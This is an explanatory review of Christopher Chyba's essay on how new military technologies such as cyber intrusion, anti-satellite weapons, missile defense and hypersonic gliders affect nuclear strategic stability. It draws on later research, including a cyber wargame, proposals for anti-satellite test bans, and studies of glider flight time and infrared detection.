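# Christopher Chyba on cyber, hypersonic, missile-defense and space threats to nuclear stability

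## Chyba's essay and its questions for judging a new technology

In nuclear policy, strategic stability means that rival states have good reason not to use nuclear weapons against each other or race to build them. In the spring of 2020, Princeton scientist Christopher Chyba published *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, an essay on how new military technologies might strengthen or upset that stability. The essay centers on eleven questions to ask about any such technology. Chyba's examples include intrusion into computer networks, anti-satellite weapons, missile defense, and hypersonic gliders, which ride a rocket into the upper atmosphere and then glide and maneuver toward a target at more than five times the speed of sound.

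Chyba is a professor of astrophysical sciences and international affairs who has worked on the ice shell of Jupiter's moon Europa as well as on arms control. According to Princeton University's profile, *Christopher F. Chyba*, Chyba first worked in government during President Clinton's first term, on the staffs of the National Security Council and the White House science office. Chyba later sat on President Obama's council of science advisers, joined the Biden transition team, and returned to the White House science office from January 2023 to January 2025. With Robert Legvold of Columbia University, Chyba also cochaired the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age*, which began from the view that the foundations of the Cold War nuclear order had badly eroded. The two edited the Spring 2020 issue of the academy's journal, *Dædalus*, which contains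 fourteen essays, including Chyba's.

Many authors had already surveyed new weapons and their likely effects, and Chyba did not want to add another survey. He hoped that anyone weighing a new technology would work systematically through its stabilizing and destabilizing effects for a particular adversary with particular forces. He invites others to change the list of questions or add to it. Much of the essay therefore consists of possibilities to check, and when Chyba writes that something "could" lead to nuclear use, he is not estimating how probable that is.

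### Deterrence and stability

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat of retaliation. A first strike is an attempt to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. As Chyba and Legvold (2020) explain in their *Conclusion* to the journal issue, such a strike makes no sense if enough of those forces would survive to devastate the attacker in return. The weapons that would survive are the retaliatory force, or second-strike force. Once the United States and the Soviet Union each had a secure one, both understood that full-scale nuclear war meant their own annihilation, whoever fired first. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction. Not much has to survive for the threat to work, since a single 750-kiloton warhead above Midtown Manhattan would kill more than 1.8 million people almost at once, according to Chyba and Legvold.

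The threat does depend on some physical facts. Weapons have to survive, sensors have to detect the attack, leaders have to believe the sensors, and an order to fire has to reach the crews. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, computers and communication links that do this work. They may have to act quickly, since a missile from a submarine could arrive in as little as six to ten minutes. So a technology can weaken deterrence without destroying any warheads if it can blind a sensor or cut a link, or if leaders merely believe that it can. Chyba and Legvold accept that even when everything works as planned, deterrence carries an inescapable chance of nuclear war by mistake, which they call "perhaps small but difficult to quantify".

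Experts disagree about what "strategic stability" means, and some use it for a world in which no state is tempted to go to war. Chyba uses it more narrowly, to mean crisis stability and arms race stability together.

Crisis stability means that states do not turn to nuclear weapons even in a crisis, including a conventional war already under way. It can fail by choice, when a leader decides that striking first is worth it, or by mistake, when leaders act on false or misread information, whether an enemy planted it or it arose by accident. It can also fail if command and control breaks down. Chyba focuses on the first use of nuclear weapons and does not address how a war might escalate afterward.

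Arms race stability means that rivals have reason to avoid cycles in which each deployment provokes a counter-deployment. Such cycles cost money and can leave both sides with weapons that make a first strike more tempting. A technology might help one kind of stability and harm the other, so whether it is stabilizing may have no single answer.

### One technology, two effects

Chyba's best illustration is a Cold War invention, the missile that carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. If a missile in a fixed underground silo carries six warheads, the number that Chyba and Legvold give for one version of Russia's SS-19, an attacker can destroy all six by using two. If the missile carried only one, the attacker would use two warheads to destroy one. Putting more warheads in each silo therefore makes striking first more attractive. It also pressures the silo's owner to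 launch early, because waiting risks losing so many warheads. Legvold and Chyba (2020) use the old phrase for this, "use 'em or lose 'em", in their *Introduction* to the issue.

Putting the same kind of missile in a submarine that nobody can find removes most of the temptation to attack it, because the attacker has nothing to aim at. Some danger remains, since a large number of warheads at sea may make the other side fear an overwhelming first strike. The technology is the same in both cases, and Chyba concludes that choices about deployment and doctrine can make its effects much better or worse. The United States and Russia tried to act on this difference in 1993 by signing START II, which would have required both to remove multiple warheads from their land-based intercontinental missiles, but the treaty never entered into force.

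Invention alone may change very little, as the history of the aircraft carrier shows. The British navy introduced the carrier in 1917 and long treated it as a scout for the battleships. The Japanese and United States navies overturned the existing order at sea by building many carriers and using them differently.

### What counts as new

Chyba calls a technology new if no country's military has yet deployed it both openly and on a significant scale, so that most of its effects on stability are still to come. The American ground-based system for intercepting long-range missiles in mid-flight is not new by this definition. Chyba acknowledges that it could still have serious consequences if it became much better at telling warheads from decoys, or if the United States built many more interceptors. But the same is true of many other deployed weapons, and Chyba leaves them all out to keep the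 subject manageable. The essay still refers to missile defense often, as a contrast to newer technologies.

Cyber weapons are harder to classify. By 2020 states had reportedly used them against uranium centrifuges and to interfere in elections. Chyba includes them because their greatest potential effect in war had not yet been demonstrated. This stretches the definition a little, since it is based on deployment rather than demonstrated effects.

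Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to a set of essays in the *Texas National Security Review*, adopt the definition for what they call emerging technologies, meaning ones that are "militarily useful but not yet widely fielded". They also note that hypersonic weapons have been used in the war in Ukraine, and that the US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 operation against Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. The technologies that were new in 2020 are becoming less so, but Chyba's questions still apply to weapons that have entered service.

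Chyba also limits the essay to technologies that could see significant deployment within about twenty years, and to their effects among the major nuclear powers. The first limit probably excludes only one candidate from a long list, the detection of submerged submarines by the antineutrinos from their reactors. The second excludes laser enrichment of uranium, which might help new countries get nuclear weapons but would do little to change arsenals that are already large.

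### The eleven questions

Chyba sorts the questions into three groups, while noting that the groups overlap. Four of them concern pace and spread:

1. Is the technology a weapon, or an enabling technology, which is not itself a weapon but has many military uses?
2. Will its cost, its complexity, the know-how it demands or its commercial uses make it spread quickly or slowly to the other major nuclear powers?
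3. Can a state make important advances that its adversaries will not see?
4. Does it advance faster than states can negotiate rules for it?

The distinction between a weapon, such as a hypersonic glider, and an enabling technology, such as artificial intelligence, matters mainly for arms control. Verification requires something outsiders can monitor, and a technology in wide civilian use offers little to monitor. Chyba's example is biotechnology, where costs are falling exponentially and commercial incentives are so strong that formal arms control "seems fanciful". One benefit of rapid spread is that it may reduce the advantage of getting the technology first.

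Technologies differ in how visible they are to rivals. A state cannot build even a minimally credible defense against long-range missiles without tests, which rivals can watch. By contrast, a cyber weapon or a secret government advance in AI may stay unknown until someone uses it, and perhaps even afterwards. A state that cannot see what its rival has is more likely to assume the worst, and may then adopt a posture in which it would use nuclear weapons more readily. Chyba says arms control eases this problem when it includes inspections and exchanges of data, as the New START treaty between the United States and Russia did.

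The next four questions concern deterrence and defense:

5. Could an attack with the technology do enough damage to bring a nuclear response?
6. Can the victim tell who attacked?
7. Could an adversary mistake its use, for intelligence or defense or some other purpose, for preparation for a first strike?
8. Can a state defend itself credibly against it, and would that defense be stabilizing or destabilizing?

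A technology can raise the risk of nuclear war even if it is useless in a first strike. The Obama administration's Nuclear Posture Review cited advanced biological weapons as one important reason for not declaring that American nuclear weapons exist solely to deter nuclear attack. A severe enough biological attack might therefore provoke a nuclear response.

The difficulty of identifying an attacker makes this worse. A missile's launch point usually reveals its owner, while lasers are harder to trace and some cyber and biological attacks may be very hard to trace. An attacker who expects to stay anonymous has less to fear, and so may launch an attack that leads to nuclear use. The victim may still trace the attack, or may decide who was responsible for reasons other than technical forensics, and the damage may be severe enough for the victim to consider nuclear retaliation.

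Misreading is a particular worry with cyber operations because the target of an intrusion may be unable to tell spying from sabotage. Chyba places defenses along a spectrum. Better disease surveillance seems purely stabilizing. Better protection of computer networks is usually stabilizing too, although some "active" forms might look like aggression. Missile defense could deter North Korea, which has few missiles, but also alarm China.

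The last three questions concern decisions in a crisis:

9. Does the technology improve first-strike capabilities so much that an adversary would be likelier to launch first, or to retaliate with less deliberation?
10. Could it substantially shorten or lengthen the time leaders have to decide, or cloud or clear their view of events?
11. Would a particular way of deploying it invite "normal accidents", the failures to which complex and very fast systems are especially prone?

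One way to retaliate with less deliberation is launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles on a report of an incoming attack, before it lands. Chyba's historical example of a large advance in first-strike capability is the combination of multiple warheads with enough accuracy to destroy even heavily hardened targets. On the question about time and information, a new technology could help or hurt, and one of Chyba's examples is hopeful. Lora Saalman, an expert on advanced weapons, has suggested that China pursues quantum encryption partly to stop an enemy from feeding false data into its communications during an American first strike. If it worked, leaders in Beijing would have better reason to trust the data from their own sensors.

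Chyba does not weight the answers to his eleven questions or give a rule for combining them, so two careful analysts could work through the list and still disagree. The rapid spread of a technology, for instance, makes a rival's head start less worrying but arms control harder. Analysts can use the list to spot claims of danger that skip a step. Legvold and Chyba stress one such step, asking whether a technology's effects really differ from those of weapons that states already have. Strategic stability also depends partly on what leaders believe, so even a clumsy or half-working deployment might disturb it.

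### The worked cases and entanglement

Chyba's essay discusses only three technologies at length: hypersonic gliders, anti-satellite weapons, and artificial intelligence combined with constant satellite surveillance. Chyba chose them from a group of technologies that Jim Mattis, then secretary of defense, told the Senate in April 2018 were certain to change the character of war. He uses cyber weapons and missile defense mainly as examples within his questions, and never applies all of the questions to either. The essay makes separate observations about these two subjects, which other authors have had to test and extend.

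Many of those observations involve entanglement, in which conventional and nuclear forces share systems or have targets close together, so that an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. Chyba uses the word in discussing hypersonic gliders. Acton (2019), in *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?*, traces the term to the political scientist John Steinbruner in 2000. Steinbruner had noticed that some of Russia's early-warning radars would be close to the fighting in any war in Central Europe, and that conventional weapons might hit them even in a minor conflict.

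*Reducing the Risks of Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Zhao and Li, 2018) describes four forms of entanglement. Non-nuclear weapons may threaten nuclear forces or the systems that control them. Some missiles and aircraft can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, as China's DF-26 missile reportedly can, and some nuclear-armed ones closely resemble conventionally armed ones. Radars, satellites and communication links may support both nuclear and non-nuclear operations. Nuclear and non-nuclear forces may also share a location, as they do at ports that host both nuclear-armed and conventionally armed submarines.

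In each case a commander could order a strike only to win a conventional battle, and the other side could mistake it for an attack on its nuclear deterrent. The result could be inadvertent escalation, which Acton (2020) defines in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* as escalation from military operations or threats that nobody intended to be escalatory. Acton, Zhao and Li report that experts and officials in China and Russia do not generally regard it as a serious risk. They argue that this confidence makes such escalation more likely, because leaders who do not expect such a misunderstanding take fewer precautions in peacetime and are quicker in wartime to assume the worst about an ambiguous event.

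Separating nuclear and conventional forces would remove much of the problem, but states have reasons not to. Acton points out that they would have to buy more satellites, some for nuclear communications only and others for everything else. Acton and colleagues suggest that China may even see an advantage in mixing the two, since an American commander who cannot tell which missiles are nuclear may hesitate to attack any of them.

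## Cyber intrusion and attacks on satellites: acts that can be mistaken for the start of a nuclear strike

When a military finds foreign software in a network that serves its nuclear forces, it has to work out who put the software there and why. According to Chyba, the intruders may only want to copy data, may want to weaken conventional forces during a conventional war, or may be preparing to disable nuclear command and control before a first strike. The victim might not be able to tell which. Chyba does not say how likely such a discovery is to lead to nuclear use.

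Two other issues Chyba raises make the problem worse. Rivals develop cyber weapons in secret, so the victim does not know what the intruder's tools can do, and the intruder may have left false clues that point to another country. "Active" defenses can add to the confusion because they might look like aggression. An endnote in Chyba's essay on this point cites a Chinese commentary on the Pentagon's shift toward "defending forward", which means entering foreign networks to go after attackers before they strike.

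### Why spying looks like sabotage

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham 2020) explains the technical reason that spying can be confused with preparation for an attack. Most serious cyberattacks have to be prepared inside the victim's own network, often for months, because the software must fit that particular target. A missile, by contrast, can be built and tested at home. Espionage code preceded Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and there is some evidence that the hackers who caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015 began as spies and only later decided to attack. An intruder's purpose can therefore change without the victim seeing any difference.

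Buchanan and Cunningham looked for signs that Washington and Beijing understand this risk. American officials recognize it in their policy on offensive cyber operations. Chinese writers recognize how hard it is to tell preparation from attack, but do not discuss the escalation that might follow. Buchanan and Cunningham conclude that the risk "cannot be dismissed", but call their findings tentative because sources are scarce and imperfect, especially on the Chinese side. The escalation they study is from political crisis to armed conflict, which falls short of nuclear use.

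Acton describes three ways in which a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear deterrent is under attack. The first is to mistake spying for an attack. States have a good defensive reason to spy on a rival's nuclear forces, which is to detect preparations for a launch. But an intruder in a network is more alarming than a satellite overhead, because a country that finds one knows that some of its defenses have failed, while a country that camouflages its missiles usually cannot tell whether the camouflage has worked. Its leaders may fear that the stolen data, such as the locations of mobile missiles, are about to guide an attack. Proving that the intruder's software can only copy files would not rule out an attack, because the intruder could send destructive code through the same security hole until engineers find and close it.

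The second is accidental spread, in which an attack aimed only at conventional forces can also infect nuclear systems. Attackers can seldom test a cyber weapon properly, because it is built for one network and stops being useful once the victim has seen it. They therefore depend on intelligence about how the victim's networks connect. Every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has missiles or aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, which are one place where nuclear and conventional networks may connect.

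In the third mechanism, a state blames its opponent for something a third party did. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered a break-in on its military networks. White House official Richard Clarke said officials "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. This is the only historical case Acton offers for any of the three mechanisms. It shows how easily officials can make this mistake under pressure, but not that the mistake leads to escalation.

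A false alarm may occur without an intrusion. If a component fails in a crisis, leaders who expect a cyberattack may blame hackers, and so may operators who would otherwise be held responsible. A false warning of incoming missiles is disproved when no missiles arrive, but no comparable event would disprove a suspicion that hidden software has disabled a command system.

It is hard to establish how much governments fear this. Acton cites Chinese scholars who find that Chinese analysts are acutely aware of the danger. Russian experts have disagreed in public. Three, including a former general in the missile forces, consider the country's nuclear command networks too isolated to hack, while another has called cyber weapons "probably the most dangerous development" among non-nuclear threats. A government that is worried enough might, in peacetime, remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized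 use of its weapons, for fear that someone could hack them, or give lower-ranking officers the authority to launch. Either step would make the government more confident that it could fire its weapons, but would also make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely.

### What 115 teams did with a cyber weapon

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer tested part of this reasoning with a wargame. They ran it between 2018 and 2020 with 580 players in 115 teams, in places including Stanford, the Naval War College, Norway and Argentina. About 71 percent of the players were American, and 16 percent said they had nuclear expertise. Each team acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor took over a border region. In the second, it invaded, mobilized its nuclear forces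 and was considering using them first.

The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. One group received a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command and control, one learned of a weakness in its own, one had both and one had neither. The weapon had a "high probability of success" and would stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Teams with the weakness read an almost identical description of their own vulnerability.

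| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the cyber weapon, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, only teams with a cyber weapon did. These teams were in two groups, of 24 and 26, so the percentages represent about eight teams in all, too few to be strong evidence on their own. The teams' written plans are better evidence. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about attacking the enemy's nuclear forces. Twenty planned to use the cyber weapon alone, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes, and only four planned to attack without it.

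Among players whose team had only a weakness of its own, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear use. No team listed fear of its weakness in its plan as a reason to fire. These results count against the simplest "use 'em or lose 'em" prediction, though some of the restraint probably came from doubt that the weapons would work. One player explained, "we didn't think we'd be able to".

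The results gave more support to Acton's worry about peacetime precautions. Many teams, though Schneider and colleagues do not report how many, responded to the weakness by handing launch authority to lower commanders or automating the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on the command network alone.

The game had a single move and no live opponent, and the weapon was far better than any that a state is likely to have. Schneider and colleagues chose such a weapon on purpose, because earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change how people behave in a crisis. If a nearly perfect weapon made no difference, a weaker one presumably would not either. That reasoning supports the finding about fear, since a severe weakness did not push teams into firing early and a milder one probably would not. It is less convincing for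 the finding about confidence, because a real government would have more reason to doubt its weapon. Acton thinks that a cyberattack could at best act as a "pause button" on an enemy's nuclear forces. Still, just over 30 percent of the teams given no cyber weapon wrote one into their second plan anyway, so the description on the card cannot explain all the confidence.

A bigger gap for Chyba's question is that the game tested the fear of losing one's weapons but not the misreading of espionage. The cards told teams who had access to their network and what that access could do, so nobody had to interpret an ambiguous intrusion, and the game ended before the other side could react. It does suggest how a dangerous intrusion might come about. Many players chose the cyber weapon because they thought it "less escalatory" than the alternatives, and their most common reason was to prevent a nuclear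 attack. The target government could easily mistake the same act for the start of a first strike.

The result also weakens the case for one of Acton's remedies, an agreement between states not to conduct cyber operations against each other's nuclear command systems. Acton argues that such an agreement could partly enforce itself, because a state that broke it would risk discovery and a response in kind. Yet in the second scenario, teams that knew their own network was exposed used the weapon even more often than teams that felt safe. Acton's other proposals, which need no agreement, are that heads of government reserve these decisions for themselves and that planners always offer them at least one option that does not target the enemy's nuclear systems.

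Trinkunas and Lin mention recent American operations against Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and Venezuela in January 2026. These fit part of the pattern in the game because the United States used cyber capabilities within larger military operations. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so we can learn little from these operations about how a nuclear-armed victim would respond.

### How the network is built

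Much of the disagreement over cyber weapons may come from treating all command networks as alike. Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the danger depends on how a network is designed. If a network has a few large hubs and serves only nuclear forces, an attacker knows what it would be hitting and can hope to cripple it, which makes a deliberate first strike more tempting. If those hubs also serve conventional forces, an attacker may attack them to win a conventional battle, and inadvertent escalation becomes the main risk. A network of many small nodes shared by both kinds of forces is hard to disable but also hard to understand, which makes accidents more likely. A network of many small nodes reserved for nuclear use would resist hacking best, but it would be the least efficient and most expensive.

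Modern American warning and surveillance networks mix these types. Launch warning once depended on a few satellites. It now draws on many kinds of sensors, so hacking any one of them achieves little. But the data flow into a few processing centers, which are much better targets. Schneider worries most about an attacker who leaves such a center running and feeds it false data. Operators who discover that one stream is corrupt may stop trusting all of them, while nuclear forces are on alert and junior commanders may have authority to fire.

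Schneider derives these claims from network theory, and outsiders know too little about real command networks to test them properly. Schneider also notes, reassuringly, that people have so far tended to be very cautious about nuclear false alarms.

### Blinding a warning satellite

Early-warning satellites, which detect missile launches by their heat, are an important part of these networks. Chyba takes his main example of an attack on them from Acton's *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). In it, China and the United States are fighting a conventional war in East Asia. Chinese commanders attack some of the satellites to help their conventional ballistic missiles get past American regional defenses, which rely on the satellites' data. But the United States also depends on these satellites to warn of a nuclear attack on its own territory, so American leaders could conclude that China is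 disabling the satellites to hide a nuclear launch.

Physical attacks on satellites are easier to attribute than cyberattacks. Chyba thinks the United States could probably trace any physical attack in space, even one by a satellite already in orbit. But it might still misjudge the attacker's motive.

Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". It can happen even if American leaders are confident that their submarines would survive, because they may still believe that a nuclear attack is coming and that China wants to weaken American missile defenses first. In the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States increased the danger by saying it might answer non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command systems with nuclear weapons. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls that threat disproportionate and thinks adversaries might dismiss it as bluster. Chyba says only that various paths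 to nuclear use would then exist. Each step of the scenario is plausible, but no war between nuclear powers has yet tested it.

Since 2020 the same danger has grown on the Chinese side. In 2019 Acton wrote that China appeared to be considering a move to launch on warning. He warned that if it made that move, American strikes on its warning systems for conventional purposes could make Beijing fear losing its nuclear forces. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a Pentagon assessment of December 2025 that China now uses large radars and infrared satellites to make such a counterstrike possible. If an American commander blinded those satellites for conventional reasons, China could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike, a misunderstanding Acton first described with the roles reversed.

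### Replacing satellites or making them harder to knock out

A 2015 Pentagon paper listed ways to keep space systems working under attack, including active defense, quick launches of replacement satellites, and spreading capabilities across more spacecraft. Its criterion was whether a measure would let American forces keep fighting. Chyba would also ask which of these measures do the most for strategic stability.

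The two tests can give different answers. A replacement satellite that reaches orbit within hours would be very useful in a long conventional war, and the prospect of one might in some cases deter an enemy from attacking the original. But a long-range missile takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States. A replacement that arrives hours later would do little to reassure leaders who have just lost their warning satellites and fear that missiles are already on the way. Chyba therefore prefers resilience in orbit, through more numerous, more varied and better protected satellites, as well as decoys, so that an attack never leaves leaders without missile warning.

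Schneider describes a shift from a few satellites to many overlapping sensors, which is the direction Chyba wanted. But the newer sensors increasingly serve both nuclear and conventional missions, and the shift makes the processing centers on the ground more attractive targets. And Acton wrote in 2019 that cost-cutting after the Cold War had left the American nuclear command system as a whole with fewer backups.

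### Banning the tests

Another approach is to limit anti-satellite weapons, which include any means of destroying, blinding, jamming or hacking a satellite. Ten years before the *Dædalus* essay, Liemer and Chyba (2010) proposed a deliberately narrow rule in *A Verifiable Limited Test Ban for Anti-satellite Weapons*. States would agree not to intentionally destroy or damage any space object above an altitude of roughly 250 to 300 kilometers in a way that creates debris.

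Two events shaped the proposal. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites at 864 kilometers, which created more than 2,300 trackable pieces of debris and roughly doubled the risk of a serious collision in a crowded band of orbits. In February 2008 the United States shot down a failing satellite at 247 kilometers, where the thin air was expected to bring down 99 percent of the debris within a week. The proposed ceiling is just above the altitude of the American intercept and below the International Space Station, at about 350 kilometers. It would also allow missile-defense tests, which the United States was conducting at about 230 kilometers.

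The rule is attractive because other countries could check compliance. Anyone with good tracking radars can see a cloud of debris. A treaty against anti-satellite weapons themselves would have to define them, which is hard because any satellite that can maneuver could ram another. A missile-defense interceptor might need only new software to become an anti-satellite weapon, and inspectors would probably miss the change.

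Liemer and Chyba accept that under this rule states could still build and stockpile the weapons, place them in orbit, fly them close to other satellites and test them below the ceiling. A country that can hit a satellite below 300 kilometers would probably be confident it could hit slower ones higher up, if its rocket could reach them. The rule would also not cover jamming, blinding or hacking.

Liemer and Chyba argued for the ban mainly as protection against debris, and its value for nuclear stability is less direct. The most important warning and communication satellites are mostly in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, or in long elliptical orbits. Acton later proposed a test ban above a set altitude to protect these satellites. If the 300-kilometer limit proved impossible to negotiate, Liemer and Chyba suggested banning tests in geostationary orbit alone. That would prevent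 much less debris, but it might keep a good part of the ban's value in preventing the blinding of warning satellites, because a successful test at low altitude is weaker evidence that a weapon would work so far out.

Governments have since taken up a related idea. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of missiles fired from Earth at satellites, and that December the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on such tests. Several other states made similar pledges, though many of them had neither such a weapon nor plans for one. Global Security Review reported two years after the American pledge that China, Russia and India had refused. An article in The Space Review recommends a treaty between the United States and China with the same 250-to-300-kilometer limit that Liemer and Chyba suggested. *Moving Beyond an ASAT Testing Ban* (2024) goes further, calling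 for a ban on developing or using any Earth-launched anti-satellite missile, with exceptions for missile defense that bring back the problem of telling an interceptor from an anti-satellite weapon.

Counterspace weapons have meanwhile spread, and Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries that are developing ways to interfere with satellites. It also mentions reports of a new Chinese interceptor missile. It counts 6,904 cataloged pieces of debris from past tests by the United States, Russia, China and India, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. But countries have used only non-destructive means in war, which a ban on creating debris would not cover.

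Close approaches to satellites can also be misread. CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* describes increasingly sophisticated Chinese maneuvers near other satellites in geostationary and similar orbits. A satellite that moves close to an American warning satellite could be inspecting it, eavesdropping on it or preparing to disable it, and in a crisis Washington would have to guess which.

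## Hypersonic gliders and missile defense: warning time, unclear targets and the fear of losing the power to retaliate

The usual worry about hypersonic gliders is that they leave leaders too little time to respond. The label "hypersonic" is confusing, because the warheads of ordinary long-range ballistic missiles are hypersonic too. Chyba notes that they can reenter the atmosphere at 29,000 kilometers per hour, about 24 times the speed of sound. Gliders differ from these warheads mainly in the path they take.

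### How a glider flies

Both weapons start on the same kind of rocket. A ballistic warhead then coasts through space on a high arc, which can peak more than 1,000 kilometers up on an intercontinental flight. No air slows it there, and its path is predictable. A glider coasts for a shorter time, drops back into the upper atmosphere, pulls up into nearly level flight and glides for thousands of kilometers, roughly 30 to 50 kilometers up. It can turn on the way before diving at its target.

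The glider's path is shorter because it skips the high arc, but the glider flies through air for most of the distance, and drag slows it the whole time. It arrives sooner only if the shorter path saves more time than drag adds.

### Do gliders arrive sooner?

Chyba cites the case for alarm made by Joshua Pollack, editor of the *Nonproliferation Review*, who wrote in 2015 that the perception of shorter decision times "is encouraging the Chinese military to modify its nuclear posture". The changes discussed in China included a higher state of alert and continuous patrols by missile submarines. Some of these steps would make nuclear use more likely in a crisis. Pollack's claim is about perception, so it could be true even if gliders are no faster than existing missiles.

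Chyba asks whether hypersonic gliders would give China less warning than submarine-launched missiles do. American submarines can already fire ballistic missiles from close to China, and the Chinese nuclear expert Li Bin has calculated that a warhead from one of them needs only 14 minutes to travel 4,000 kilometers. Chyba does not calculate a flight time for gliders, but he urges military analysts to work out when, if ever, they would shorten the warning.

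By a rough estimate, a glider at a constant 6 kilometers per second would take about 11 minutes to glide 4,000 kilometers, or nearly 13 with drag. The boost and the return to the atmosphere take more time, but they also cover distance. In a computer model from *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright 2021), the glide begins 10.1 minutes after launch, when the weapon has already traveled 3,100 kilometers. The remaining 900 kilometers would take about two and a half minutes, plus a little for the final dive, for a total of about 13 minutes, compared with Li's 14. The one-minute difference means little because the two figures rest on different assumptions. If Chinese leaders have too little time to decide, that was already true because of submarines.

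Tracy and Wright were mainly interested in longer flights. They assumed their glider weighed 1,000 kilograms and generated 2.6 times as much lift as drag, basing it on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle that flew in 2010 and 2011. They put a ballistic warhead of the same weight on the same rocket, so only the flight path would differ.

The physics of the glide is fairly simple. Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, give a formula for the drag force, from which the glider's loss of speed each second follows:

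deceleration = g × (1 − V²/Vₑ²) ÷ (L/D)

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, V is the glider's speed, L/D is its ratio of lift to drag, and Vₑ is orbital speed, about 8 kilometers per second, at which it would stay up without any lift. The closer the glider is to that speed, the less lift it needs and the less drag it creates. As it slows, it needs more lift, which creates more drag. At 6 kilometers per second it slows by about 1.6 meters per second every second, and at 3 kilometers per second by about twice that. In Tracy and Wright's model, a glider that starts at 6 kilometers per second has lost half its speed after 6,000 kilometers.

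For a target 8,100 kilometers away, the formula gives a total flight time of about 26 minutes before the final dive. Tracy and Wright found that, over intercontinental distances, a ballistic missile arrives sooner than a glider if it flies a depressed trajectory, which is a flatter and lower arc. On the standard arc, which uses the least energy, the ballistic missile is somewhat slower. Either way, the difference is too small to support the claim that gliders hit distant targets "in a fraction of the time".

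### What satellites can see

Warning time depends on detection as well as flight time, because leaders cannot start deciding how to respond until an attack is detected. Ground-based radar can detect a warhead high in space from far away, but the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying glider until it is within several hundred kilometers. A glider detected at 400 kilometers and moving at 3 kilometers per second would arrive in little more than two minutes. Gliders could therefore sharply reduce warning for a country that relies on such radar, even though they fly no faster than the alternatives.

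Early-warning satellites change this, since they see the heat of the rocket at launch. Tracy and Wright went further and claimed that American satellites could also see the glider itself for most of its flight, because friction with the air heats its surface to well over 1,000 degrees. Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission From a Generic Hypersonic Glide Vehicle*, disputed the heat calculation. They found two errors:

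- Tracy and Wright had tilted the glider too little. To get the lift they assumed, it would have to fly with its nose about 14 degrees up, which shelters the upper surface, the one satellites see, from the oncoming air.
- Their formula for heating, which its creators had fitted to just two cases from the Space Shuttle, gave temperatures that were much too high.

Candler and Leyva instead simulated the airflow in detail and got a far weaker signal. The table gives the results for a glider at 6 kilometers per second, in kilowatts per steradian, which measures the infrared power sent in a given direction.

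| American satellite system | Weakest signal it can detect (estimate) | Tracy and Wright's model | Candler and Leyva's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Support Program (older) | 20 | 43 | 3 |
| Space-Based Infrared System (newer) | 6 | 370 | 22 |

The newer satellites would still see the glider, though the older ones would miss it. Responding to the critique, Tracy and Wright (2023) welcomed the new data and noted that their main conclusion still held. They also found that an earlier simulation by Chinese researchers gave a signal of about 100, compared with about 18 in Candler and Leyva's, and that a difference in altitude explains only some of the gap. Nobody has settled which simulation is right. The margin matters most for slower gliders, which are cooler.

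None of this affects the flight times. Candler and Leyva also found that the glider is lighter for its drag than Tracy and Wright had assumed, which would make it fly higher, in thinner air. But Wright and Tracy show that the drag on the glider hardly changes, because it settles at whatever altitude gives it the lift it needs.

Detecting a glider is also easier than tracking it. According to Aerospace America, engineers designed the newer satellites mainly to detect launches, not to track missiles afterwards. With only a launch alert, leaders would know that something is coming but not where it is going.

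The satellites in these calculations are American, while Pollack's worry was about China. When Tracy and Wright published their model, China was reportedly still developing warning satellites with Russian help, so in Pollack's time it had good reason to fear a glider that could fly under its radars. The Pentagon now believes that China has infrared satellites in service. These remove much of the glider's advantage as long as they work, but an enemy could blind them.

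### Hidden targets

Chyba suspects that the danger of gliders may come from a property other than their speed. He draws on Dean Wilkening, a defense analyst at Johns Hopkins University, who argues that gliders maneuver so well that their targets would be "difficult to discern until the last few minutes before impact". If the United States fired gliders at Chinese air bases or conventional missile units during a war over Taiwan, China's leaders would see them coming but could not rule out that they were heading for nuclear forces. Chyba calls this a de facto entanglement of conventional and nuclear targets, which could pressure the leaders to launch nuclear weapons while the gliders were still in the air.

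Physics partly limits how well a glider can hide its target, because turning shortens its range. In an example from Wright and Tracy, a glider at Mach 10 turns 30 degrees to one side and then back to its original heading. This moves it only about 100 kilometers to the side of its old path and cuts its total glide from 985 kilometers to about 565. Tracy and Wright estimated that once a glider has become too slow and cool for the newer American satellites to detect, it could still reach targets across an area about the size of Pennsylvania.

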